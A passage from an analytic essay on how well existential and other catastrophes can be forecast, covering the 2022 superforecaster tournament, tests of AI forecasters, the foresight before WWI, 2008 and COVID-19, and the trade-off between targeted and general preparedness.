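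Participants have offered more mundane explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant had about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and often waited more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A better format would probably have changed a few more minds.

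The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Existential risk is a common concern in that movement, so some of the gap between the groups' forecasts may come from who agreed to take part.

### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 tournament questions that events had settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

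Both groups underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
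| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, where the experts look clearly better, but they overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their advantage on AI may therefore come partly from general optimism about technology, as well as from knowledge of AI.

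Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

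The simple rules are still not good guides to existential risk, because someone who always predicted no change would have an excellent record until civilisation ended.

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but it didn't. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants' views of the danger were similar to everyone else's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only 38 questions, luck probably accounts for much of the difference between participants' scores, which would hide any real connection. More questions will resolve in 2030.

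Astral Codex Ten notes that humanity's survival to 2100 would barely help show whether the experts' 3% forecast of extinction from AI or the superforecasters' 0.4% was more accurate. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right should, if humanity survives, think it about 50.7% likely that the superforecasters were right.

### What the questions leave out

Nearly all of these questions are about whether something will happen, when, or how much. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the year of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad without knowing anything about the methods that would win it. Of the five levels of prediction, the tournament covers how often catastrophes happen, how severe they are, and, through separate questions about each hazard, which kind happens. It barely tests predictions of mechanism or sequence.

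Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, summarises the teams' discussion of mechanisms. Those who thought AI could cause extinction mentioned nanobots, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. Sceptics replied that the logistics would be extremely hard, and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. But two forecasters who each wrote 3%, one because of bioweapons and the other because of nanobots, would get the same score.

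Forecasters disagree even about which hazards are more dangerous. The superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction by 2100, while Ord rated engineered pandemics over thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. The estimates aren't fully comparable, because Ord counts every existential catastrophe, not only extinction. The superforecasters' pathogen forecasts also came from a separate survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas. But these differences seem too small to explain the reversal.

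The same survey suggests that most of the disagreement over AI is about what would happen after AGI arrives, including how such a system could kill people and whether anyone could stop it. Among those who answered, the median superforecaster raised the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The median expert went from 2% to 6%. Agreeing about when AGI will arrive would therefore narrow the gap between the two groups only from ninefold to sixfold.

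Forecasters could test some of this by asking about the early steps of a pathway. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Good questions like these are probably hard to find. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so the outcomes would do little to show which group was right.

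### Models of political instability

Statistical models of political crises are easier to test, because civil wars start and governments collapse fairly often. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), studied countries worldwide from 1955 to 2003. Their model distinguished countries that became unstable from those that didn't with over 80% accuracy, two years in advance. It used only a few variables, and the type of political institutions was the most important. Partial democracies split into factions were especially prone to instability.

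That is impressive, but less useful to a government than it sounds, because most countries are stable in most years. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 cases become unstable, and the model classifies 80% of each group correctly. It will flag 16 of the 20 that become unstable, along with 196 of the 980 that stay stable, so only about one warning in thirteen will be correct.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, reassessed the model and found that its accuracy had varied a lot over time. It was highest from 1995 to 2004, the same period the original researchers had used to check it, and was relatively poor afterwards. They found that the Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies rather than partial democracies, didn't fully explain the decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict had similar problems.

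Some decline in accuracy would be unsurprising even if the causes of instability stayed the same, since a model that becomes famous for doing well in one period has probably been a little lucky. But Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes do change. They also warn that accurate predictions don't prove that a model has the mechanism right. For example, factional partial democracies could have been unstable in the 1990s because they had recently lost a superpower's support. A model without a variable for that loss would keep predicting instability in such countries after its effects had faded.

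Clauset found that the overall rate of large wars between states could have been constant for two centuries. Together, these results suggest that the frequency of political violence may be more stable than its causes, although they concern different kinds of conflict. This is discouraging for anyone trying to foresee the pathway to a catastrophe. Researchers discovered that the instability model was out of date by testing it against new crises, but a model of existential catastrophe could not be tested this way.

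### Forecasts about AI and forecasts by AI

People who forecast the arrival of AGI similarly have no track record, because no forecast of AGI has yet resolved, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. (Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed and checked the work.) They cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, which couldn't distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. They also doubt that skill at short-term, well-defined questions carries over to long-term, vague ones.

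AI researchers' forecasts are very sensitive to the wording of the question. In a large survey, their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Deployment could take longer than invention, but 69 years is a long time if machines can already do everything better. The 2047 date was also thirteen years earlier than the one in a survey conducted a year before. Sarma and colleagues put little trust in specific dates, and more in the general movement towards earlier ones and in measurements of computing power and investment.

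AI systems also make forecasts. Wang and colleagues tested eight recent models on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, such as whether British economic growth in the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The models could search only material published before that date. On the 54 questions that had a counterpart on Polymarket, a prediction market, the leading models did about as well as the market price, but without search every model did worse. These comparisons rest on few questions, and earlier studies mostly found that AI forecasters did worse than such markets.

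In absolute terms, the models were only modestly accurate. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate, had a Brier score of about 0.17, which is about 31% lower than the 0.25 that results from always answering 50%. On about a quarter of the questions, the models on average did worse than always answering 50%, whether or not they could search. When most published forecasts were wrong, as they were about one film's opening weekend, the models found and repeated them. Searching also helped little with geopolitics, perhaps because so much writing about it is commentary and competing predictions. Most writing about existential catastrophes is of the same kind, so an AI forecaster would probably have similar trouble with them.

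Progress in AI forecasting could still help show how predictable the world is. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* expects that within a year or two, AI forecasters will either level off around the best human performance or go far beyond it. If they level off, that would suggest people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. If they go far beyond it, that would mean human forecasters have been missing a lot of usable evidence. It would also be a reason to hope for more detailed forecasts of smaller disasters, though it would not be direct evidence about unprecedented ones.

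### Using the numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. The tournament gives their view considerable support. Serious people still disagreed widely after months of discussion, their short-run records don't show whom to believe, and the scoring rules barely penalize a tenfold exaggeration of a small risk.

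How the question is asked can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement, thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. This is plausible, but if the format changed their answers by even a factor of 1,000, a thousandth of the factor for the public, the effect would still be far larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups.

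The case for stating numbers anyway is that policymakers have to judge the risk either way. A government that spends nothing on a risk is acting as though the risk were negligible or impossible to reduce, and that assumption is easier to challenge once somebody has written it down. Numbers can also show where people disagree, as the follow-up question about AGI did. Without them, "a serious risk" could mean 20% to one person and 0.1% to another, and they might never notice.

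Participants also agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. The superforecasters did this despite thinking nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, possibly because they considered AI more neglected. This suggests that people can use such forecasts without agreeing on the figures. Baum, who would often leave a risk unquantified, could argue that the figures were therefore unnecessary.

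Narayanan and Kapoor's objection seems right for any policy that depends on the exact number. In a simple cost-benefit calculation, a 3% risk of extinction justifies about eight times as much spending as a 0.38% risk, and there is no good evidence for choosing between the two estimates. The objection is weaker when a rough estimate will do, as with a safety measure cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the risk is 0.1%.

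Even a well-calibrated probability is of limited use in deciding what to do. Sarma and colleagues note that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether any particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions about how the forecast would differ under different policies. A government preparing for something like the imaginary pandemic of 2045 would want to know how much laboratory inspections would lower the risk and how much backup water pumps would. Forecasters would need some idea of how the catastrophe would happen to answer that.

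## How past catastrophes compared with what had been foreseen

Forecasting tournaments rarely ask people to predict a mechanism, but past disasters allow a rougher test. People wrote about a great European war, a collapse in house prices and a worldwide epidemic before each happened. We can compare what they wrote with what happened at all five levels, from how often such disasters occur to the order of events within one.

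### The First World War

The most famous forecast of the First World War came from Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who had spent eight years studying modern armies. In *Is War Now Impossible?*, an abridgement of his work that appeared in English in 1899, he reasoned from improvements in weapons. New magazine rifles fired several shots without reloading and were accurate at much longer range, and smokeless powder hid the man firing. Bloch cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench could stop 336 of 400 attackers as they crossed the last 300 yards. He concluded that "everybody will be entrenched in the next war", that neither army could reach the other, and that the fighting would last until one side ran out of food and money. He expected Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy to face France and Russia, with about ten million men under arms.

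Most of this came true. Trenches soon ran from the North Sea to Switzerland, the war lasted more than four years, and hunger helped to bring down the Russian and German governments. (Italy stayed out at first and then joined the other side.)

Although Bloch was mostly right about what the weapons would do, he made serious mistakes, and he was mostly wrong about how people would use them. He expected armies to stop trying to win by attacking after one or two slaughters, but they kept trying until 1918. When his interviewer, the journalist W. T. Stead, suggested that armies firing so fast would run out of ammunition, Bloch replied that there was always plenty, but by 1915 several armies were desperately short of shells. His main thesis was that a great war had become impossible. When Stead pressed him, he explained that he meant no state could win one without destroying itself. That claim is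 easier to defend, since four empires collapsed, but Britain and France won and kept their political systems.

Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, reports that historians now doubt that the generals of 1914 ignored such warnings and expected to be home by Christmas. German planners wanted a quick victory because they feared they would lose a long war. 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* notes that Alfred von Schlieffen, who shaped the German plan, was convinced that France would fall within weeks, but his successor Helmuth von Moltke had doubts. Moltke decided not to invade the Netherlands, partly so that Germany could keep importing goods through it if the war dragged on. Britain began raising armies that could not fight until well into 1915. Morgan-Owen explains that the talk of a war "over by Christmas" arose partly to shame men who had not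 yet enlisted.

Officials could plan for a short war while expecting a long one, just as someone may run for a train they expect to miss. Their plans alone therefore don't show what they foresaw. Many officers seem to have foreseen the long struggle that Bloch predicted and gone to war anyway.

Hardly anyone foresaw how the First World War would start. Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, looks at what investors believed, because they were among the best-informed people of the time and had money at stake. British government bonds yielded 3.33% on 26 June 1914, two days before a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and the same on 24 July, the day after Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum. Over the same period, Russian yields didn't move, German yields rose from 3.90% to 3.95%, and only Austrian yields rose noticeably, from 4.71% to 5.00%. A week later, panic had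 closed the stock exchanges of London, New York and all of continental Europe, and London's did not reopen until January.

Hanedar, Göktan and İnce (2025) use bond prices to argue that investors had begun to anticipate major wars because of regional conflicts in Africa and the Balkans. This needn't contradict Ferguson, because investors could have worried for years about some kind of war without suspecting in mid-July that one was two weeks away.

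Chance is part of the explanation. According to 1914-1918-Online's *July Crisis 1914*, the first attempt to kill the archduke failed, and his hosts changed his route but apparently didn't tell the driver, who took a wrong turn and stopped in front of another assassin. But the murder alone didn't start a war. On 5 July Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary whatever it did. Two days later, ministers in Vienna agreed to make demands so harsh that Serbia would almost certainly refuse them. They waited to deliver the demands until the French president was about to sail home from Russia, so that France and Russia could not easily agree on a response.

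Most other governments knew little of this because Vienna and Berlin concealed it. A clerk taking minutes in Vienna on 7 July could have said that war with Serbia was likely within weeks, but a banker in London could not. How predictable an event is therefore depends on who is predicting it. Even the clerk could not have been sure that the war would spread. The great powers had settled several earlier crises through conferences and mediation, which was reasonable but misleading evidence that they would contain this one.

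### The financial crisis of 2008

After the 2008 financial crash, many officials said that nobody had predicted it. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, found twelve analysts who had. He included only people who had published the warning themselves, explained their reasoning, linked falling house prices to a recession and said roughly when it would happen. For example, the British commentator Fred Harrison wrote in 2005 that the property market would turn at the end of 2007 or early in 2008. The economist Wynne Godley argued in 2006 that even a small slowdown in household borrowing would lead to a long period of weak growth before 2010.

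Officials were much less worried. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in February 2005 that he did not expect anything like a collapsing housing bubble. Later that year he praised complex financial products for spreading risk and so making the financial system more resilient.

Bezemer thinks the difference lies in the models. The analysts who gave warnings mostly tracked who owed what to whom. If people fund their spending by borrowing against houses that keep rising in value, spending will fall when they stop borrowing, even if nobody defaults. Central banks' models largely left out such debts, so they could not show when an increase in debt was dangerous.

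Banks made a different mistake by underestimating the chance that many borrowers would default at once. Their statistical models' estimates of this risk depended heavily on how strongly defaults were connected. Suppose that an investment made from 100 mortgages loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default, and that each borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country, in which case each borrower has a 32% chance of defaulting, and that otherwise each has a 2% chance. The average is still 5%, but the chance of a loss is now about 10%. Real models allowed for some connection between defaults, but they relied on data from decades without a nationwide fall in American house prices.

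Most people who were right about housing said little about how the losses would spread. The short forecasts that Bezemer quotes mention house prices, debt and recession, but not a run in which banks stop lending to one another. That run almost brought down the system, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis*. Economists who studied international finance looked mainly at imbalances between countries, which were modest between America and Europe. If a German bank borrows $100 billion in New York and lends it back to American home buyers, the net flow between the countries is zero, but the bank can still fail if the home buyers stop repaying or its lenders want their money back.

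Before the 2008 financial crash, many leading economists predicted a different crisis. They feared that China would suddenly sell its huge holdings of American debt, which would push the dollar down and American interest rates up. China didn't sell, and the dollar rose as frightened investors bought American government bonds. Prospect's *How economists predicted the wrong financial crisis* (2018), a review of Adam Tooze's history of the crash, therefore calls the claim that economists failed to see a crisis coming "only half true".

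### COVID-19

In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to its list of research priorities. The name stood for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease, a description that fits COVID-19 but would also fit almost any new epidemic. The entries for SARS and MERS on the same list gave a better idea of what was coming, because both diseases, like COVID-19, are caused by coronaviruses.

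The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, one of two more detailed exercises in 2019, from January to August. In its scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus back from China, and officials had to cope with a projected 586,000 American deaths. The exercise exposed shortages of protective equipment, confusion about which agency was in charge, and disagreements between states about closing schools, all of which recurred during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020.

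In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held a pandemic exercise called Event 201. In its scenario, a fictional coronavirus spread from bats to pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The World Health Organization later estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

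The exercises were a poorer guide to how the disease would spread. Many people passed on COVID-19 before they had symptoms or without ever having any, so health workers could not stop it just by finding and isolating the sick, as they had with SARS in 2003. A plan for influenza also relies on having antiviral drugs and a standard way of making vaccines. Event 201 came closer, since people with mild symptoms could easily spread its fictional virus.

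Neither exercise prepared officials for what governments would do. The organisers of Event 201 recommended keeping travel and trade going during a severe pandemic. Governments instead closed their borders, and by April 2020 they had told roughly half the world's people to stay at home. The Event 201 scenario also assumed that no vaccine could be ready within a year. Britain authorised one in December 2020, less than a year after China had reported the first cases.

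It isn't quite fair to call these errors, because designers choose an exercise's scenario to test people, and it need not be the most likely one. For the same reason, it isn't fair to credit Event 201 with predicting a coronavirus. In Clade X, the same centre's exercise a year earlier, extremists released an engineered virus. As with the 1975 reactor study, a match is less impressive when there were many scenarios.

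### The five levels compared

| Level | First World War | 2008 financial crisis | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Many officials expected a great war sooner or later, but Bloch called one impossible | A few analysts expected a crash within years, while most officials did not | Health agencies expected another serious epidemic but could not say how soon |
| How severe | Bloch was right about the scale but exaggerated the collapse | Some analysts expected a deep recession, while officials expected little harm | The death tolls in the exercises were roughly the right order of magnitude |
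| Which kind of hazard | Right: a war between the two alliances | Right about housing and debt, though many leading economists feared a sale of dollars | Partly right: one exercise used a coronavirus and the other influenza |
| By what mechanism | Right about trenches, stalemate and hunger, wrong about attacks stopping | Right about debt, but few foresaw the run between banks | Right about shortages and confusion, mostly wrong about silent spread and lockdowns |
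| In what sequence and when | Almost entirely missed | Harrison got the date about right, but few foresaw the sequence | Missed |

Foresight generally gets worse towards the bottom of the table, although Harrison's date shows that a forecast can be wrong at one level and right at a lower one. In the mechanism row, people did best on things they could inspect beforehand, such as the range of a rifle, the amount of household debt or the number of masks in a warehouse. They did worst at predicting how generals, bankers and governments would react.

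However, the table makes the forecasters look better than they were. Most of its successes come from the best document available at the time, and we can tell which documents were best only because we know what happened. In 1913 a reader could have found respectable authorities who promised that the great powers would never fight again. In 2006 someone who trusted the most eminent economists would have been watching China instead of the mortgage market.

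### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in the 1970s using an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups that it had ended in different ways, then asked how likely each outcome had been. People gave a higher probability to the outcome they had been told about, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

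Hindsight also affects how we read old warnings. Someone who reads Bloch's book today will notice the trenches and may pass over his claim that the bayonet was obsolete because soldiers would never get within a hundred yards of one another. A staff officer in 1900 had no way of knowing which of Bloch's claims would prove right. Ferguson makes a similar point about historians, who trace the origins of the war back to the 1870s or the 1900s, although the financial newspapers of the time gave almost no sign that it was coming until late July 1914.

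The bias can also make people look more foolish than they were. The evidence that Morgan-Owen describes suggests that the planners who prepared for a short war understood the danger of a long one quite well. But if a long war seems obvious in hindsight, planning for a short one looks deluded, and for decades many historians wrote about a "short-war illusion". The planners can still be criticized for knowingly accepting a terrible risk.

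### False alarms

We remember the warnings that came true and forget most of the others. Some good examples of the others appear in Ferguson's own paper, which he finished in May 2008. He was worried that investors were ignoring the danger of nuclear terrorism, and he quoted three estimates:

- Richard Garwin, who helped to design the hydrogen bomb, put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year.
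- Matthew Bunn estimated a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years.
- Graham Allison thought such an attack on a major city more likely than not by 2014, if governments kept doing what they were doing.

No such attack has happened. If Garwin had been right, the chance of no explosion in the 18 years from 2008 to 2026 would have been about 2%, so his estimate was almost certainly too high. Bunn's estimate left a 71% chance of ten quiet years, so the quiet decade that followed is little evidence for or against it. Allison's estimate is the hardest to judge because it was conditional. Governments did take further steps to secure nuclear material, and he could say that these steps prevented an attack.

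Any forecaster whose predicted disaster didn't happen can say that the warning prevented it, and sometimes this is true. The Institute for New Economic Thinking mentions this as a possible defence of the economists who feared a Chinese sale of dollars. Their warnings may have been one reason Hank Paulson, the US Treasury Secretary, worked so hard to reassure Beijing. To tell a prevented disaster from an imaginary one, we need evidence about what happened between the warning and the outcome, such as whether Chinese officials seriously considered selling. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 40 million people against a swine influenza that never spread far beyond one army base. The vaccine fairly clearly didn't prevent an epidemic, because the virus had already failed to spread before the vaccinations began.

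Bezemer acknowledges that, with enough commentators guessing, somebody will always have predicted whatever happens. He answers that lucky guessers would have had little theory in common, whereas his twelve analysts shared an interest in debts and balance sheets.

This is a reasonable start, but people who share a theory can also be wrong together. We would need to know how many analysts used the same approach and predicted nothing, or predicted a crash in Japan or Germany that never came. One of the twelve, the newsletter writer Kurt Richebächer, forecast in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst in the "foreseeable future". An investor who sold everything on that advice would have missed several years of rising prices. His account of the mechanism may still have been right, which is another reason to score mechanism and timing separately.

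### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start from a full set of forecasts, including those that now look silly, instead of from a disaster. Researchers might take every pandemic exercise that governments ran between 1990 and 2020, or every article on financial risk that certain journals published in 2006, and count how many described something that later happened.

The researchers would also need to decide in advance what counts as a success. "A new respiratory virus spreads worldwide" is much easier to predict than "people spread it before they feel ill". If the researchers choose the criterion after reading about COVID-19, they can make almost any exercise look either prophetic or useless. Ideally, the scorers wouldn't know what had happened. That is impossible for COVID-19, but possible for an obscure epidemic or banking crisis that they have never heard of.

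Forecasters would help most by giving probabilities for several possible mechanisms. If the general staffs of 1913 had each written down the chance that a European war would last more than a year, we could score their answers, and historians wouldn't have to work out from railway timetables and shipping orders what the officers had believed. The forecasts would also have to beat a simple rule, such as assuming that the next war will be like the last one. Bloch would probably have passed this test, since he ridiculed the idea of learning tactics from old books, and the last war between great powers in western Europe had ended within a year.

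Such a test would still treat misses and false alarms as equally bad, which they often aren't. If a precaution costs a hundredth as much as the disaster it would prevent, it is worth taking even if only one warning in fifty is correct. Warnings that are often wrong can therefore be good enough for deciding whether to store masks, although they would be a poor basis for closing every airport.

### Disasters that would leave no second chance

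None of these disasters came close to ending humanity, so the pattern may not hold for one that would. Three cases is also a small sample, and disasters with famous warnings are the easiest to study. AIDS killed tens of millions of people, and nobody seems to have written anything like Bloch's book about it beforehand. If we included more disasters like AIDS, the row for mechanism would show less foresight.

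Foresight would probably be worse for existential catastrophes. Bloch could study the siege of Plevna in 1877, where improvised earthworks held up the Russian army for months, and he had casualty figures from several recent wars. Pandemic planners had SARS and a century of influenza. In both cases, forecasters could see the mechanism at work in smaller events before the large one arrived. They have no similar events to study when a hazard has never caused even a small disaster.

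Forecasters found reactions the hardest thing to predict. This weakness matters even more, because reactions would help to decide whether humanity survived a catastrophe. The financial system survived in 2008 because governments and central banks rescued it, and vaccines saved many lives in the pandemic. In Baum's formula, reactions like these help to determine *P*₂, the chance that a disaster becomes bad enough to count as existential.

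Bloch expected more political collapse than occurred, and the Event 201 scenario had several times as many deaths as the real pandemic. People who imagine extreme disasters may tend to underestimate how well others will cope, which would be some comfort, but these cases can't show that they do, because nobody could have studied a disaster that humanity failed to survive.

People learn from catastrophes, but less than we might hope. Ferguson finds that investors remembered 1914 and moved their money defensively in the late 1930s, as soon as they saw another world war coming. The lessons were of limited use because governments by then controlled markets much more tightly and the war affected prices differently. He suggests, more tentatively, that a world war stopped influencing investors after about 25 years.

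## Preparing for named threats or for any threat

Humanity can't recover from an existential catastrophe and prepare better for the next one, so governments have to choose their precautions in advance. Targeted preparedness works against one named pathway, as a vaccine does against one virus. General preparedness, such as food reserves and backup power, reduces the harm whatever the pathway. The better choice depends largely on how predictable the pathway is.

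### The break-even point

Suppose that a government can afford one measure. A targeted measure would remove 80% of the risk if the forecast names the right pathway, and nothing otherwise. A general measure would remove 30% whatever happens. If *q* is the chance that the forecast is right, the targeted measure removes 80% × *q* on average, so it wins when:

0.8*q* > 0.3, or *q* > 37.5%

If the total risk is 1% over a century, the general measure lowers it to 0.7%. The targeted measure lowers it to 0.6% if the forecast has a 50% chance of being right, but only to 0.8% if that chance is 25%.

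This test is harder to pass than it looks, because *q* is the share of the total risk from the exact pathway the measure blocks. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 0.38% and extinction from any cause at 1%. AI's share would then be about 38%, almost exactly the break-even point, though medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other. But AI could cause extinction through many pathways. If a measure worked only against AI-designed pathogens, and these made up a third of the risk from AI, *q* would be about 13%.

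The threshold is the general measure's effect divided by the targeted measure's. If the general measure removed only 10% of the risk, the targeted one would be better as long as the forecast was right more than 12.5% of the time. A measure aimed at the wrong pathway may still do some good. If a factory built to make influenza vaccine could switch to other viruses, and so removed 10% of the risk even when the forecast was wrong, the threshold would fall from 37.5% to about 29%.

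The comparison so far assumes that both measures cost the same. If the general measure cost three times as much, the same money would buy three targeted measures, which would remove more risk if their three pathways together made up more than 37.5% of the total. If the general measure cost a third as much, the government could buy three general measures for the price of one targeted measure. If each removed 30% of the remaining risk, together they would remove about 66% (1 − 0.7³). A single targeted measure would then remove more risk only if the forecast behind it was right more than 82% of the time.

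Governments can also split the money. Suppose that half the budget buys a smaller targeted measure, which removes 60% of the risk from the named pathway, and the other half buys a smaller general measure, which removes 20% of whatever is left. This much of the original risk would remain:

| Chance that the forecast is right | All targeted | All general | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 70% | 75% |
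| 30% | 76% | 70% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 56% |
| 80% | 36% | 70% | 42% |

Splitting the budget is best when the forecast is between about 21% and 62.5% likely to be right. This is because half the budget achieves more than half of the effect that the full budget would have on either option. If it achieved only half, splitting would never be best. A government should therefore be wary of splitting a small budget between measures that work only at full scale.

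### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide precautions by when they take effect. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. A hazard has to get past all three layers, so the probability of extinction is:

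*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that prevention fails, *g* is the chance that response then fails, and *e* is the chance that resilience fails after that. If these are 10%, 20% and 5%, the risk of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves that risk to 0.05%.

A cut of two percentage points reduces the risk more when the probability is smaller. It would remove a fifth of the risk at the prevention layer, a tenth at the response layer and two-fifths at the resilience layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability people can halve the most times with a given budget. For a large asteroid, *g*, the probability at the response layer, is close to 100%, because the damage is worldwide before anyone can respond. They would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food production rather than on response.

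For most hazards, they expect each layer to offer some cheap improvements before further ones become expensive. A large enough budget should therefore cover all three layers, while a small one may run out before a second layer is worth funding. Their formula counts only extinction, but prevention also spares people the disaster itself, so anyone who also cares about smaller catastrophes has a reason to spend more on prevention than the formula implies.

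Shared weaknesses complicate the result. Suppose that governments cooperate well 90% of the time, and each layer then has a 10% chance of failing. During the other 10% they barely cooperate, and each layer has an 80% chance of failing. On average, a layer fails 17% of the time, and an analyst who multiplied 17% by itself three times would get a risk of about 0.5%. The true figure is:

0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.8³ ≈ 5.2%

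That is more than ten times as high, and about 98% of it comes from the periods of poor cooperation.

Halving one layer's chance of failure still halves the total risk if the improvement works in both good and bad periods. But international laboratory inspections might work only while governments cooperate. If inspections halved the chance that prevention fails in those periods but not in others, they would lower the total risk by less than 1%. Making periods of poor cooperation half as common would lower it by almost half.

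Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they don't model interactions between layers, but they discuss "risk factors" that weaken several layers at once. A regional war could do this by making governments less willing to work together, even if it never spread. One catastrophe could also leave humanity unable to survive another that it would normally have survived. Their much smaller example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to the airport where they collided that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

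### Measures that cover a class of hazard

Between a vaccine for one virus and a food reserve for any disaster are measures that work against a whole class of hazard. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify each catastrophe three times, once for each layer:

| Catastrophe | How it starts | How it grows | How it causes extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malice | In many small steps | People carry it everywhere |
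| A false alarm leads to nuclear war and nuclear winter | Accident | In a few large steps | It ruins the environment people need |
| A proxy war becomes a nuclear war, and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | In a few large steps | Survivors have lost abilities they need and die out later |

The two nuclear wars involve the same weapons but need different kinds of prevention. Better warning systems might stop the one that starts with a false alarm, but would do little about the proxy war. The false alarm has more in common with the laboratory accident in the imaginary pandemic of 2045 than with the proxy war. If operators of dangerous equipment had to insure against the damage they might cause, laboratories and some military contractors would have a reason to be careful.

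Damage that grows in many small steps gives people more chances to respond, but delay makes the problem larger. If the number of infections doubles every three days, officials who respond twelve days late face 16 times as many infections. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend early detection and plans that officials can carry out quickly and that the disaster won't disable. For example, instructions for a power cut should not be stored only on a computer.

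A class measure can be the best choice for someone who knows the kind of hazard but not the mechanism, as many forecasters roughly did before past disasters. Suppose one pathway accounts for 20% of the total risk and its whole class accounts for 65%. A measure that removes 80% of the pathway's risk lowers the total by 16%. One that removes 50% of the class's risk lowers it by 32.5%, slightly more than the general measure's 30%.

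### The case for targeted measures

The best argument for targeted measures is that some have completely solved the problem they targeted. Vaccination and contact tracing eradicated smallpox, which better hospitals and larger food stores could not have done. The treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals worked because scientists had identified the chemicals and few companies made them. Astronomers can already predict the paths of asteroids, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it.

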